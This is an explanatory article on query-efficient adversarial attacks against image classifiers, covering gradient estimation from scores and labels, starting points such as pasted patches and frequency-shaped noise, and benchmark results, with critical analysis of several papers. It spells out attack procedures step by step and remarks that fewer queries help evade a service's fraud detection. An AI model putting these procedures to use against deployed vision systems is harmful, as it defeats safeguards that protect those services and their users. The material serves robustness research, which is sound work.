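# Query-efficient adversarial attacks: better starting points and adaptive optimisers such as Adam

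## Black-box attacks and what a query costs

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied targets are image classifiers, which may mislabel an altered picture of a bird even though a person still sees the same bird. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which change to make, but one who can only submit images and read the answers has to search for it, which can take thousands of queries for one picture. Attackers can shorten the search by starting from a better point or by improving how they choose each new attempt, for instance with momentum or with Adam, an optimiser developed for training neural networks.

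### What the attacker is looking for

In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write an adversarial example as x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. The attacker tries to push the model's output as far off as possible while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. Size is usually measured by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value).

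An ℓ2 figure means little without the image size, because the same change to every pixel value has a greater ℓ2 length in a larger image, although its ℓ∞ size stays the same. A photograph from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually enters a model as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnails, has 3,072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every one shifts by 8/255, a typical ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ2 length of the shift is about 12 on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

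An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which is much harder. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) tested both kinds in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, using 20,000 queries per ImageNet image. The median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones.

How hard the search is also depends on what the attacker can see:

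- **White-box.** The attacker has the weights and can compute the exact gradient, that is, how fast the model's error changes with each pixel value. The usual method is PGD (projected gradient descent): take a gradient step, pull the image back inside the size limit, repeat.
- **Score-based.** The attacker sees the model's confidence in each class but none of its workings.
- **Hard-label.** The attacker sees only the top predicted class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, marked this out as a category of its own, on the ground that deployed systems rarely reveal scores.

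"Black-box" normally covers both score-based and hard-label attacks, but Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, use it only for score-based attacks. An attacker can also avoid queries by building adversarial examples on a surrogate model, but these often fail to fool the target model, especially in targeted attacks.

A query is one input sent and one answer received. Queries cost money, though not much. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) priced a million calls to one commercial image-moderation service at about $2,400 in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Queries also take time. Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so 25,000 queries would have taken about 14 minutes. Detection is probably a more serious problem for the attacker. As Chen and colleagues point out, a service can treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud and filter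 it out, and an attack that needs fewer queries produces a smaller burst.

### Start, direction, step

A query-based attack chooses a starting point, estimates a direction in which to move, and takes a step based on that estimate. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method for optimising a function whose gradient is unavailable. The method estimates the gradient from function values, combines the estimates gathered so far into a direction, and updates the point. The paper's algorithm covers the starting point in one line at the top.

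A score-based attack can often start at the clean image, since the attacker can watch the scores shift from the first query. A hard-label attacker sees only the label, which is the same for every point close to the clean image. The search therefore has to start from an input that the model already misclassifies, which may be far from the clean image. Chen and colleagues started their targeted runs from an arbitrary image of the target class. They suspected that this could trap the search in a bad local minimum, and left better starting points to future work.

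Two recent papers give different reasons for the field's slow progress. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that most hard-label attacks innovate only in the search and start from random noise, a random image or a perturbation that pushes every pixel value the same way. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise the update step, because earlier attacks improved the gradient estimate but still used it in plain gradient descent.

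Later methods differ in which of these parts they change. Some change the first part, the starting point, by beginning from another image, pasted patches, a pattern built from the image's own frequencies, or a gradient computed on a surrogate model. *GuidedRay* (2026) also changes this part, replacing a fixed opening direction with varied ones that depend on the target class. Other methods change the estimate by averaging away noise or reusing old queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mixes surrogate gradients into it. Adam, momentum and the sign step (move every pixel value by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient) change the third part, how the attack turns the estimate into a move. Some attacks change more than one part at once, which makes it harder to tell which change reduced the number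 of queries. Liu and colleagues, for instance, pair their new start with a new search.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the attacker can compute a loss L(x) from the model's scores, such as the confidence in the correct class. Pick a random direction u, take a tiny step μ along it, and see how much the loss changes:

estimate = [L(x + μu) − L(x)] / μ × u

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector, and the average of this vector over many random directions is very nearly the true gradient.

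A single estimate is very inaccurate, however, because in a space with d dimensions, one per pixel value, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If each entry of u is a standard Gaussian, the slope is typically about as large as the gradient's length, while u has a length of about √d. The estimate is therefore roughly √d times too long, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. On ImageNet, √d is about 388. The expected squared error is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, consistent with the O(d) growth that Liu and colleagues give in their primer.

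Averaging over b directions divides this error by b. The attacker needs about d directions to bring the error down to the size of the gradient, and with d queries it would be simpler to nudge each pixel value in turn. Shrinking μ does not help, because the noise comes from the choice of direction. Making μ too small increases the error, because the difference between the two scores becomes smaller than the rounding error.

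Attacks can still succeed with a poor gradient estimate. Liu and colleagues cite results for an earlier score-based attack, SignHunter, in which correct signs for the top 20 to 30 per cent of the gradient were enough for success rates above 70 per cent.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted from earlier work on gradient-free optimisation, was an early method to exploit this tolerance. The attacker draws Gaussian directions u, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu for each one, weights every direction by the resulting confidence in the target class, and averages them to estimate the gradient. The attacker then runs ordinary PGD with a sign step, using this estimate in place of the exact gradient. A budget of L queries with N queries per estimate allows L/N steps, so using more queries to improve each estimate leaves fewer steps.

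On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. In the same paper, the median rose when the attacker had less access to the scores, reaching 49,624 queries with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with labels alone. The label-only attack succeeded on 90 per cent of a smaller set of 100 images. It used a substitute score, which the researchers computed by repeatedly adding random noise to the image and recording how highly the target class ranked.

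### When only the label comes back

A finite difference is useless on labels. Nudge the image and the label stays put, so the measured slope is zero, except at the decision boundary, where the label jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a smoothly varying number out of labels. Their attack, OPT, searches over directions. For a clean image x₀ with correct label y₀ and a model that returns the label f(x), they define

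g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

Here g(θ) is the distance from the clean image, in direction θ, at which the label first changes. For a targeted attack the condition becomes f(…) = t, where t is the target label. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, so the attacker can minimise g much like any smooth function. The direction with the lowest g gives the smallest perturbation.

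The attacker measures g(θ) by binary search on a segment that starts at a point with the correct label and ends at a point with a wrong one. They query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label flips, and repeat, so each query halves the uncertainty. Locating the boundary within 0.01 on a segment of length 50 means narrowing it by a factor of 5,000, which takes 13 queries (2¹² = 4,096 and 2¹³ = 8,192). Lengths of that order occur on ImageNet. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an older attack still had a median ℓ2 perturbation of 36.86 after its first 1,000 queries.

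Each measurement of g takes thirteen queries, so estimating its gradient from measurements along 200 slightly different directions takes about 2,600 queries per update.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) cut this to 200. The attacker tests whether a nearby direction is better than the current one, without measuring how much better, by querying a single point at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If the model mislabels that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction, which is therefore an improvement. If the label is correct, the boundary is farther away. The attacker adds up the random directions, each with a plus or minus sign from its own test, and uses the sum as the estimated gradient.

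The ratio of 13 to 1 is only a rough guide to the saving. When the new direction is close to the old one, an OPT attacker brackets the boundary by moving out or in 1 per cent at a time from the last known distance. At a distance of 50, this gives a bracket of 0.5 and can reduce the number of queries to about eight. But OPT divides differences in g by 0.005, so an error of 0.01 in g becomes an error of 2 in the slope. The attacker therefore has to measure g more precisely than in the example, which takes more queries. Cheng and colleagues put the number at tens of queries per evaluation in their Sign-OPT paper.

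What does the attacker lose by throwing the magnitudes away? Surprisingly little. Ma and colleagues derived how well the sign-based estimate lines up with the true gradient. With γ the cosine of the angle between the two, q mutually perpendicular random directions and d pixel values,

average of γ² = (1/d) × [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]

For 200 directions on ImageNet, this gives a typical cosine of 0.029. Exact slopes along the same directions would give √(q/d), or 0.036, so the signs keep four-fifths of the alignment with about a thirteenth of the queries. Using the full 2,600 queries for sign tests raises the cosine to 0.105, nearly three times what 200 exact measurements give. The cosine still falls as d grows. On CIFAR-10, the same 200 tests give a cosine of 0.20, seven times higher than on ImageNet, because the images are smaller.

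### Four hard-label attacks

Ma and colleagues sort hard-label attacks into two families. Boundary searches, such as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, move a misclassified image along the decision boundary towards the clean one. Ray searches, such as Sign-OPT and RayS, adjust a search direction.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from uniform random noise that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from any image of the target class. Each iteration tries a random step at constant distance from the clean image, then a small step towards it, and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. The attack does not estimate a gradient, and it uses rejected attempts only to tune the step sizes.

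Each iteration of HopSkipJump uses a binary search to return to the decision boundary, then queries the model on random probes around the point it finds. It estimates the gradient by averaging the probe directions, flipping the sign of those whose probes are classified correctly. The attacker then steps along this estimate, halving the step size until the new image is misclassified. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the iteration count.

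In **Sign-OPT**, the attacker measures g along 100 random directions and starts from the best. Each update uses 200 one-query sign tests, a line search to choose the step size, and a new measurement of g.

Chen and Gu's **RayS** searches only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, because successful ℓ∞ perturbations tend to change most pixel values by the maximum amount allowed. The attacker starts with every entry at +1 and flips the signs of the whole direction, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. The attacker tests each flip with one query at the best distance so far, and runs a binary search only if the model misclassifies the image at that distance. RayS needs no gradient estimate or step size, but it handles only untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

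### Two ways to keep score

Researchers usually fix a query budget and then report one of two things. The success rate is the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the size limit before the budget runs out. It converts directly into the model's accuracy under attack: multiply the clean accuracy by one minus the success rate. A model that is right 76 per cent of the time, facing an attack that succeeds on half of the images it gets right, is left with 38 per cent. The other measure is the mean size of the perturbation when the budget is spent. It suits hard-label attacks, which hold some misclassified image at every moment and only have to shrink the change. (Many papers also quote an average number of queries, a figure with flaws of its own.)

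The Sign-OPT paper reports both measures for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Each cell below shows the mean ℓ2 perturbation, followed by the share of images with a perturbation under 3.0. Guessing Smart is a variant of the Boundary Attack whose proposals are less random.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63; 0% | 17.40; 16.6% | 4.62; 41.6% |
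| OPT | 83.85; 2% | 16.77; 14% | 4.27; 34% |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69; 12% | 13.27; 12% | 12.88; 12% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19; 8% | 2.99; 50% | 1.21; 90% |

A smaller mean perturbation does not always come with a higher success rate. At both 30,000 and 160,000 queries, OPT has a smaller mean perturbation than the Boundary Attack but a lower success rate. Guessing Smart's mean perturbation falls slowly while its success rate stays the same, so the reduction brings no more images under the limit.

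A few images on which the attack has made little progress can also greatly raise the mean. This may partly explain why the Boundary Attack averages 209.63 here after 4,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues report a median of 31.95 after 5,000, also on a 50-layer ResNet. The two tests also used different images and perhaps different starting points. Cheng and colleagues recommend the median in the text of the Sign-OPT paper but report averages in the table.

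Which attack performs better can depend on the query budget. Guessing Smart beats Sign-OPT on both measures at 4,000 queries but loses badly at 30,000. Sign-OPT uses 200 sign tests per update, so a budget of 4,000 queries allows fewer than 20 updates, and the final perturbation still depends a good deal on the starting point. With 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT can make hundreds of updates, and the quality of the gradient estimate and the step should matter far more than the starting point.

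## Starting from noise, another image or pasted patches

An attacker can start at the clean image, which the model classifies correctly, and search for a change that makes the model misclassify it. Alternatively, the attacker can start at an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the clean image. The first approach uses queries to find a misclassification, while the second uses them to shrink a perturbation that starts far over the limit.

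An attacker who starts from the clean image has to use queries to reach another class. Even with confidence scores, the NES attack typically needed more than 10,000 queries to reach a chosen class. With labels alone, the attacker has to move far from the image in some direction and check the new label. Nearly any direction eventually changes the label, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but most directions don't lead to the class a targeted attack needs.

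*GuidedRay* reports how often such starting directions miss the target class. For each of 5,000 ImageNet images, the researchers took the direction towards a random photograph from outside the target class, kept only the sign of each pixel difference, and checked 200 distances along the resulting direction. Only 0.5 per cent of these directions reached the target class at any of those distances, compared with 10 per cent of directions towards a photograph of the target class. A direction towards a target-class photograph can still miss because an attack of the RayS type moves every pixel value by the same amount, so its path does not normally pass through the photograph itself, which certainly has the right label.

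Attacks that can follow the straight line to the photograph avoid this problem. One query confirms the photograph's label, and a binary search then takes about a dozen more to find the point on the line where the label changes. Most of the queries come after that, because the point is usually far from the clean image and the attacker has to move along the decision boundary in small steps to get closer. This is probably one reason HopSkipJump's targeted runs, which started this way, ended with much larger perturbations than its untargeted ones.

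### Noise, plain colours and stripes

Random noise is the simplest misclassified input to start from. The attacker draws images with random pixel values until the model mislabels one. This suits only untargeted attacks, because the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the noise gets.

Noise is also far away. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniformly random value differs from a given pixel value x by a mean squared amount of

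1/12 + (x − ½)²

The first term alone gives an ℓ2 distance of 112 over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, whatever the image shows. The binary search removes much of this distance before the main attack begins. The usual alternative to noise is a random photograph from another class, which the attacker needs anyway for a targeted attack.

The second term in the formula, summed over the image, is the squared distance to a plain grey picture, so grey is almost always closer than noise. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, chose grey for a different reason. They argued that all pixels in a uniform grey image should affect the model's output about equally, whereas in a photograph some pixels matter much more than others and the attacker uses queries to find out which. The attacker can also make each grey pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.

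However, Du and colleagues' images do not resemble real pictures. Their attacker wants the model to output a given class and does not care what the image looks like. Someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system without a photograph of its owner might have the same goal. The result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because there is no clean image to alter.

The tests were score-based and targeted, and used Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. Every run started from the same grey image, and each of the 1,000 classes was the target in turn. With its ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 still in place, the NES attack needed a mean of 3,948 queries, about a third of the median of 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported from real photographs. Removing the limit on the perturbation only lowered the mean to 3,770. Perturbing one square of 64 × 64 pixels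 and repeating it across the image cut the number of values to search from 268,203 to 12,288 and lowered the mean to 1,959 queries. Adding momentum lowered it to 1,701. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the blank start and the smaller search space, and little from allowing bigger changes.

RayS starts from an all-ones direction instead of an image, and following that direction brightens the whole picture evenly until the label changes. In Chen and Gu's published algorithm, the first test flips every sign with no limit yet on the distance, so the first query is in effect a black image. If the model gives that image a wrong label, the attacker has a valid direction after one query and can start the binary search. ADBA, a later attack that Liu and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper, uses the same all-ones start and saves queries by comparing flips in pairs.

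The all-ones direction needs no extra images or random draws, but it is a crude start. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the boundary was two to three times as far away in ℓ2 distance along this direction as it was when starting from noise or a random photograph. The all-ones direction is nearly useless for targeted attacks, since there is little reason to expect a uniformly brighter or darker picture to look like the target class. When *GuidedRay* tested RayS with random target classes on ImageNet, RayS failed on all 1,000 images within 5,000 queries.

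Square Attack is a score-based attack that changes small squares of the image at random. Its ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down at random by the full amount the perturbation limit allows. The striped image is already within the limit, so the attacker never has to shrink the perturbation. The model may still classify it correctly, but a score-based attack can start from such an image.

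### Copying patches from the target class

*Copy and Paste*, a short workshop paper on starting points by Brunner, Diehl and Knoll (2019), argued that researchers had put great effort into the search but had hardly discussed where it begins. The paper dealt with targeted hard-label attacks, which normally started from a complete photograph of the target class.

They wanted a starting image that was close to the clean image, so that less of the perturbation remained to be removed, and that differed from it in only a few places, so that the attacker had fewer pixel values to search. A complete photograph, even the closest one in a large collection, changes nearly every pixel, and most of those changes have little effect on the label. For example, if a model recognises a lion mainly by its face, including the grass behind the lion adds distance but does little to change the label.

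Their method therefore cuts out the important parts and pastes them onto the clean image:

1. Take several photographs of the target class.
2. Run each through a surrogate model and compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the predicted class.
3. Smooth and amplify the map until it covers connected patches instead of scattered pixels. A raw map reflects the quirks of one model, while a smooth patch is more likely to contain the object itself.
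4. Scale and shift the patches at random and blend them into the clean image, making 50 candidates.
5. Sort the candidates by distance from the clean image and submit them to the target model in that order. The first to get the target label becomes the starting point.

Only the last step uses queries. Brunner and colleagues usually found a starting point within the first ten candidates, and found one for every image in their test. If all 50 candidates had failed, the attacker could have enlarged the patches or gone back to complete photographs.

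They used these starts with their earlier biased Boundary Attack, which is listed as Guessing Smart in the Sign-OPT comparison. The attack suits pasted patches because it can concentrate its random proposals on pixels that differ from the clean image. If the patches cover a tenth of the picture, the attacker has about 27,000 values to change instead of 268,203.

The test attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. An attack succeeded once the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation fell below 25.89, which is the norm of a 0.05 change to every pixel value at this image size. The table shows the share of images on which each version had succeeded after a given number of queries, including those used to find the starting point.

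| Start and attack | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest photograph, original attack | 4% | 9% | 25% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches, original attack | 29% | 38% | 63% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, tuned attack | 32% | 49% | 74% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's abstract gives the saving as 81 per cent, from 5,485 queries to 1,028. Those figures come from the top and bottom rows of the table, which differ in both the starting point and the attack's settings. The researchers had tuned the settings to suit the new starting point. Changing the starting point alone cut the median by 72 per cent, to 1,541. They did not run the tuned attack from the closest photograph, so the table doesn't show how much tuning would have helped the old starting point.

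In other respects the comparison is fair to the older method. Its baseline starts from the closest photograph in a large collection, which is better than starting from a random one. The medians also match the points at which attacks on half of all the images had succeeded, so an attack could not improve its median by failing on difficult images. Changing only the start raised the success rate by 25 percentage points at 500 queries and by 38 at 2,500, but by only 10 at 15,000, when attacks from the old start had largely caught up.

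Some of the pasted images were under the limit before the attack had done anything, including one with a snake patch that needed a single query, so it is hard to say what should count as success. The ℓ2 limit adds up changes over the whole image, which allows a large change in one place. A patch just under 60 pixels square, about 4 per cent of the picture, can differ from the original by a quarter of the full brightness range and still pass, although a person would see it. Brunner and colleagues themselves said that a picture that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, and that benchmarks should use measures closer to human perception. Part of the reduction in queries therefore comes from a generous limit. A strict ℓ∞ limit would probably suit pasted patches much less, because it caps the change to every pixel value.

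The method also assumes more than hard-label access. The attacker needs photographs of the target class and a surrogate model to find the patches, although the search itself does not use the surrogate's gradients. The surrogate was an Inception-ResNet, closely related to the model under attack, and both the photographs and the test images came from the ImageNet validation set. Brunner and colleagues expected any reasonable way of cutting out the object to work, but they tested only this one.

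### When the starting image decides the result

In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) found that an attack with a poor start often cannot reach the small perturbation it would have reached from a better one, even with many more queries. They looked for what they called hard cases on CIFAR-10: pairs of a clean image and a starting image for which an attack still had an ℓ2 perturbation of at least 0.9 after 50,000 queries. In one such case, where the attack was meant to make the model label a car as a dog, even 100,000 queries brought no improvement.

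They then took 100 hard pairs for the Boundary Attack and another 100 for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, replaced each starting image with ten random photographs from the dataset, and ran the attacks again with 50,000 queries per start. For all three attacks, the size of the final perturbation depended heavily on the starting photograph. Which photograph worked better also varied by attack. With two pictures of dogs, for example, the Boundary Attack did better from the first, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the second.

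Vo and colleagues had picked these pairs because the attacks on them ended badly, so a fresh start would improve some of them by luck alone. But they also ran the test on a sample balanced across classes, which they had not selected for failure. The older attacks' results still varied a good deal with the starting image on that sample, though these attacks all reached similarly small perturbations on pairs chosen for being easy.

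The likely cause is a local minimum, as Chen and colleagues suspected in their HopSkipJump paper. The decision boundary is uneven, so an attacker who accepts only improvements can get stuck at a point where every small move makes things worse, even though a much closer point exists elsewhere. The starting point determines which of these points the attacker reaches. Vo and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model with only two input values. They ran each attack 100,000 times from one unlucky start. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point on the boundary, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5 per cent of runs. Moving the start could let all three find it.

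Vo and colleagues object to trying several starting images. They say that nobody knew how to recognise a good one before the attack, and that finding one by trial and error uses up queries and makes detection more likely. In their own experiment, ten starts at 50,000 queries each come to half a million queries for one clean image. An attacker could abandon the worst runs early, but would then have to guess from the first few thousand queries where each run will end.

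Copy-and-paste, which their paper does not cite, only partly addresses this objection. Its ten or so test queries confirm that a start has the right label, and the sorting ensures that it is close, but neither shows whether the attacker will get stuck later. Sign-OPT measures 100 random directions and keeps the best, which has the same weakness, because the direction that is shortest initially may still lead to a poor local minimum.

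Vo and colleagues instead made the search less dependent on its starting point. In RamBoAttack, the attacker runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, then moves small blocks of pixels back towards the clean image, keeping each change only if the model still predicts the target label. Sign-OPT then refines the result. On 1,000 ImageNet pairs, the version that starts with HopSkipJump reached a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 4.80 after 50,000 queries, compared with 7.09 for HopSkipJump alone. After 25,000 queries the two were close, at 11.33 and 11.91. This method helps mainly late in an attack, whereas pasted patches help most within the first few thousand queries.

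### The starts that remain in use

Pasted patches and grey images have not become standard starting points. Brunner, Diehl and Knoll complained in 2019 that researchers neglected the starting point, but the usual starts that Liu and colleagues listed in 2026 were still noise, random images and all-ones. Targeted attacks still usually start from a complete photograph of the target class. HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and two newer boundary attacks, Tangent and Bounce, all started from one in the tests that *GuidedRay* reports.

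GuidedRay also begins with such a photograph, but uses it to produce many candidate directions. The attacker rotates, crops or recolours the photograph, or adds noise to it, and takes the signs of its differences from the clean image. One query then tests the resulting direction at the same ℓ2 distance from the clean image as the altered photograph. If the model returns the target label, the attacker starts the RayS search from that direction. If not, the attacker discards it, even though it might have worked at another distance. After a set number of failures, the method falls back on the all-ones direction. In the targeted tests that number equalled the whole query budget, so no queries were left for the fallback.

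This means trial and error takes few queries, but it fails on some images. In a test on ImageNet, sets of 200 varied directions contained a working one only 55 per cent of the time. If each direction had an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching the target class, at least one of the 200 would almost always work. Success evidently depends heavily on the particular clean image and photograph, and altering the same photograph again does not always help.

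Having several photographs to choose from helps much more. With one photograph per target class and a loose ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, *GuidedRay* had a success rate of 40.2 per cent on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5 per cent for HopSkipJump from the same photograph. With 30 photographs to choose from, GuidedRay's rate rose to 77.4 per cent. The older attacks had only one photograph each, so these tests don't show how much they would gain from a choice of 30.

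## A start built from the image's own frequencies

DPAttack, a hard-label attack that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, builds its starting direction from the clean image alone, whereas GuidedRay uses photographs of the target class. In DPAttack, the attacker measures how much the image varies at each spatial frequency, from broad areas of tone to fine texture. They then generate random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keep only the sign of each value. This produces a direction of plus and minus ones, like those in a RayS search, without using any queries. A new search then refines the direction. The attack is untargeted and designed mainly for ℓ∞ limits.

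### From frequencies to plus and minus ones

A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, with one coefficient for the strength of each wave. On a square block of pixels, the waves become patterns that range from a flat tone through broad stripes to a fine checkerboard. DPAttack applies the transform to small blocks, as JPEG compression does. The attacker converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of, for example, 8 × 8 pixels. At that size, a 224 × 224 image has 784 blocks per channel and 64 coefficients per block. The three channels together have 150,528 coefficients, the same as the number of values in the original image.

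The attacker then builds the direction in four steps:

1. For each channel and each of the 64 frequencies, collect the 784 coefficients, one per block, and compute their standard deviation. This gives 192 standard deviations.
2. Draw a random number for every coefficient from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the standard deviation of that frequency, and add it to the coefficient.
3. Transform the result back into pixels and subtract the clean image.
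4. Replace each negative value with −1 and every other value with +1.

Because the transform is linear, the subtraction in step 3 removes the original picture and leaves only the noise. The direction therefore depends on the clean image only through those 192 numbers, and the bird's position in the picture does not affect it. *SurFree* (2020) had already used an image's DCT to shape random search directions, but it scaled each random coefficient by the size of the matching coefficient in the image.

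Photographs vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones, so the strongest part of the noise is the constant component of each block. This gives most pixels in a block the same sign, so the signs form patches about the size of a block. Liu and colleagues support this by counting runs, or unbroken stretches of equal sign along a row of pixels. They find about 20,000 runs per ImageNet image for blocks 4 pixels wide, 11,000 for 8 and 6,000 for 16. The counts would be about 18,800, 9,400 and 4,700 if all pixels in a block shared one random sign, and about 75,000 if the noise in every pixel were independent.

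Constructing this direction uses no queries, but testing and comparing directions does. The best block width varies between models, so one version of DPAttack tests several widths on each image, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model. The other version uses a fixed width, which Liu and colleagues chose because it had the highest average success rate in their tests. A real attacker would not know which width that is. Both versions also build a second direction from randomly coloured squares and keep whichever reaches the decision boundary sooner. That comparison takes about 13 queries.

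### How close the start is

Liu and colleagues measured how far an attacker must move from the clean image before ResNet-50 changes its label. They compared their start with noise, with random photographs, and with RayS and its successor *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), which both begin from all-ones. They also tested two patterned starts that ignore the image's frequencies. One cuts the list of pixel values into equal segments of alternating sign, and the other takes its signs from the difference between the clean image and a grid of randomly coloured squares.

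| Start | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Median ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 0.318 | 49.7 |
| Random photograph | 0.362 | 0.364 | 55.2 |
| All-ones, RayS | 0.518 | 0.533 | 147.8 |
| All-ones, ADBA | 0.354 | 0.339 | 114.9 |
| Alternating segments | 0.108 | 0.072 | 39.3 |
| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 | 35.1 |
| Image frequencies | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 |

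The frequency start is the closest on every measure, but the ℓ∞ figures exaggerate its lead over noise. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any pixel value. The frequency start changes every value by the same amount, whereas noise changes some values far more than others. Gaussian noise with an ℓ2 length of 49.4 changes a typical value by about 0.13, but its largest change averages 0.363. This noise is 4.7 times as far from the original image as the frequency start by the ℓ∞ norm, but only 1.7 times as far by ℓ2 length.

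The two all-ones rows should also agree, because they use the same direction, but one may include the first few flips of the search. Either way, the boundary is several times farther away along the all-ones direction than along any of the patterned starts.

The alternating segments and coloured squares have medians of 0.072 and 0.083, close to the frequency start's 0.069. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign, with a little more from matching the image's frequencies. This is plausible because an image classifier's first layers combine neighbouring pixels, so independent changes largely cancel but uniform ones do not. Chen and Gu relied on a similar regularity in RayS, which flips blocks of values instead of single ones.

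### Does the model's sensitivity follow the image?

Liu and colleagues explain the start's success differently. They argue that models are most sensitive to the frequencies at which photographs vary most, so noise with the image's own frequency mix targets those sensitive frequencies. To test this, they added noise at one frequency at a time to 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They then correlated these increases with the variance of clean images at each frequency.

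For ViT-B-32, a vision transformer (a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the correlation was 0.81 in the brightness channel and about 0.9 in both colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was 0.91 and 0.96 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness (p = 0.80), so there is no sign of a relationship there. The paper nevertheless describes the correlation as strong and significant for both models. It also reports that every model tested was much less sensitive to colour noise than to brightness noise. The premise therefore fails on ResNet-50 in brightness, the channel that matters most, although this is the model on which the start was shown to be so close to the boundary.

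Another of their experiments also suggests that the image's own variances do not closely match the model's weak points. Putting all the noise into the one frequency to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and by 5 at 500. A close match should have left less to gain. However, the same noise cut the success rate on the vision transformer by 21 points, and an attacker who does not know the target model cannot tell which frequency to choose. For that attacker, clean-image variances are a reasonable compromise even if they do not match each model's weak points well.

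### The alignment theorem

The paper also offers a proof that the start points, on average, partly along the gradient. Let u be the sign of the true gradient at each of the d pixel values. The theorem concerns the share of signs in the starting direction that agree with u, minus the share that disagree, and gives a lower bound for its average:

average agreement ≥ γ − ε_sur, where γ is the mean over all pixel values of (2/π) arcsin ρ

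Here ρ is the correlation, at one pixel value, between the noise and a stand-in for the gradient. The stand-in, which Liu and colleagues call a surrogate, is a random signal whose strength at each frequency follows the measured sensitivity. It does not come from a surrogate model. The arcsine converts the correlation between two Gaussian variables into a measure of how often their signs agree. A correlation of 0.1 gives γ = 0.064, so 53.2 per cent of the signs match. The term ε_sur is the agreement lost in moving from the stand-in to the true gradient. The theorem guarantees positive alignment only if ε_sur is smaller than γ, so with a correlation of 0.1, an ε_sur of 0.064 or more would remove the guarantee.

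The theorem also assumes that the noise and the stand-in are positively correlated on average across frequencies, but the procedure gives no reason to expect this. Two independent noise signals can have the same strength at every frequency and still be uncorrelated. The attacker draws the noise without querying the model, so any pattern is as likely as its exact opposite, and the noise's agreement with the gradient averages zero, as it does for ordinary noise. Patchy noise may line up more strongly with a particular gradient, but it is just as likely to line up with the gradient's opposite.

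Liu and colleagues measured a higher cosine similarity with the gradient sign for their starting point than for the others. The theorem does not explain this result, but choosing among several patterns by querying the model could, since the model's answers carry information about the gradient. The measured distances are better evidence for the starting point than the proof is.

### Comparing directions in pairs

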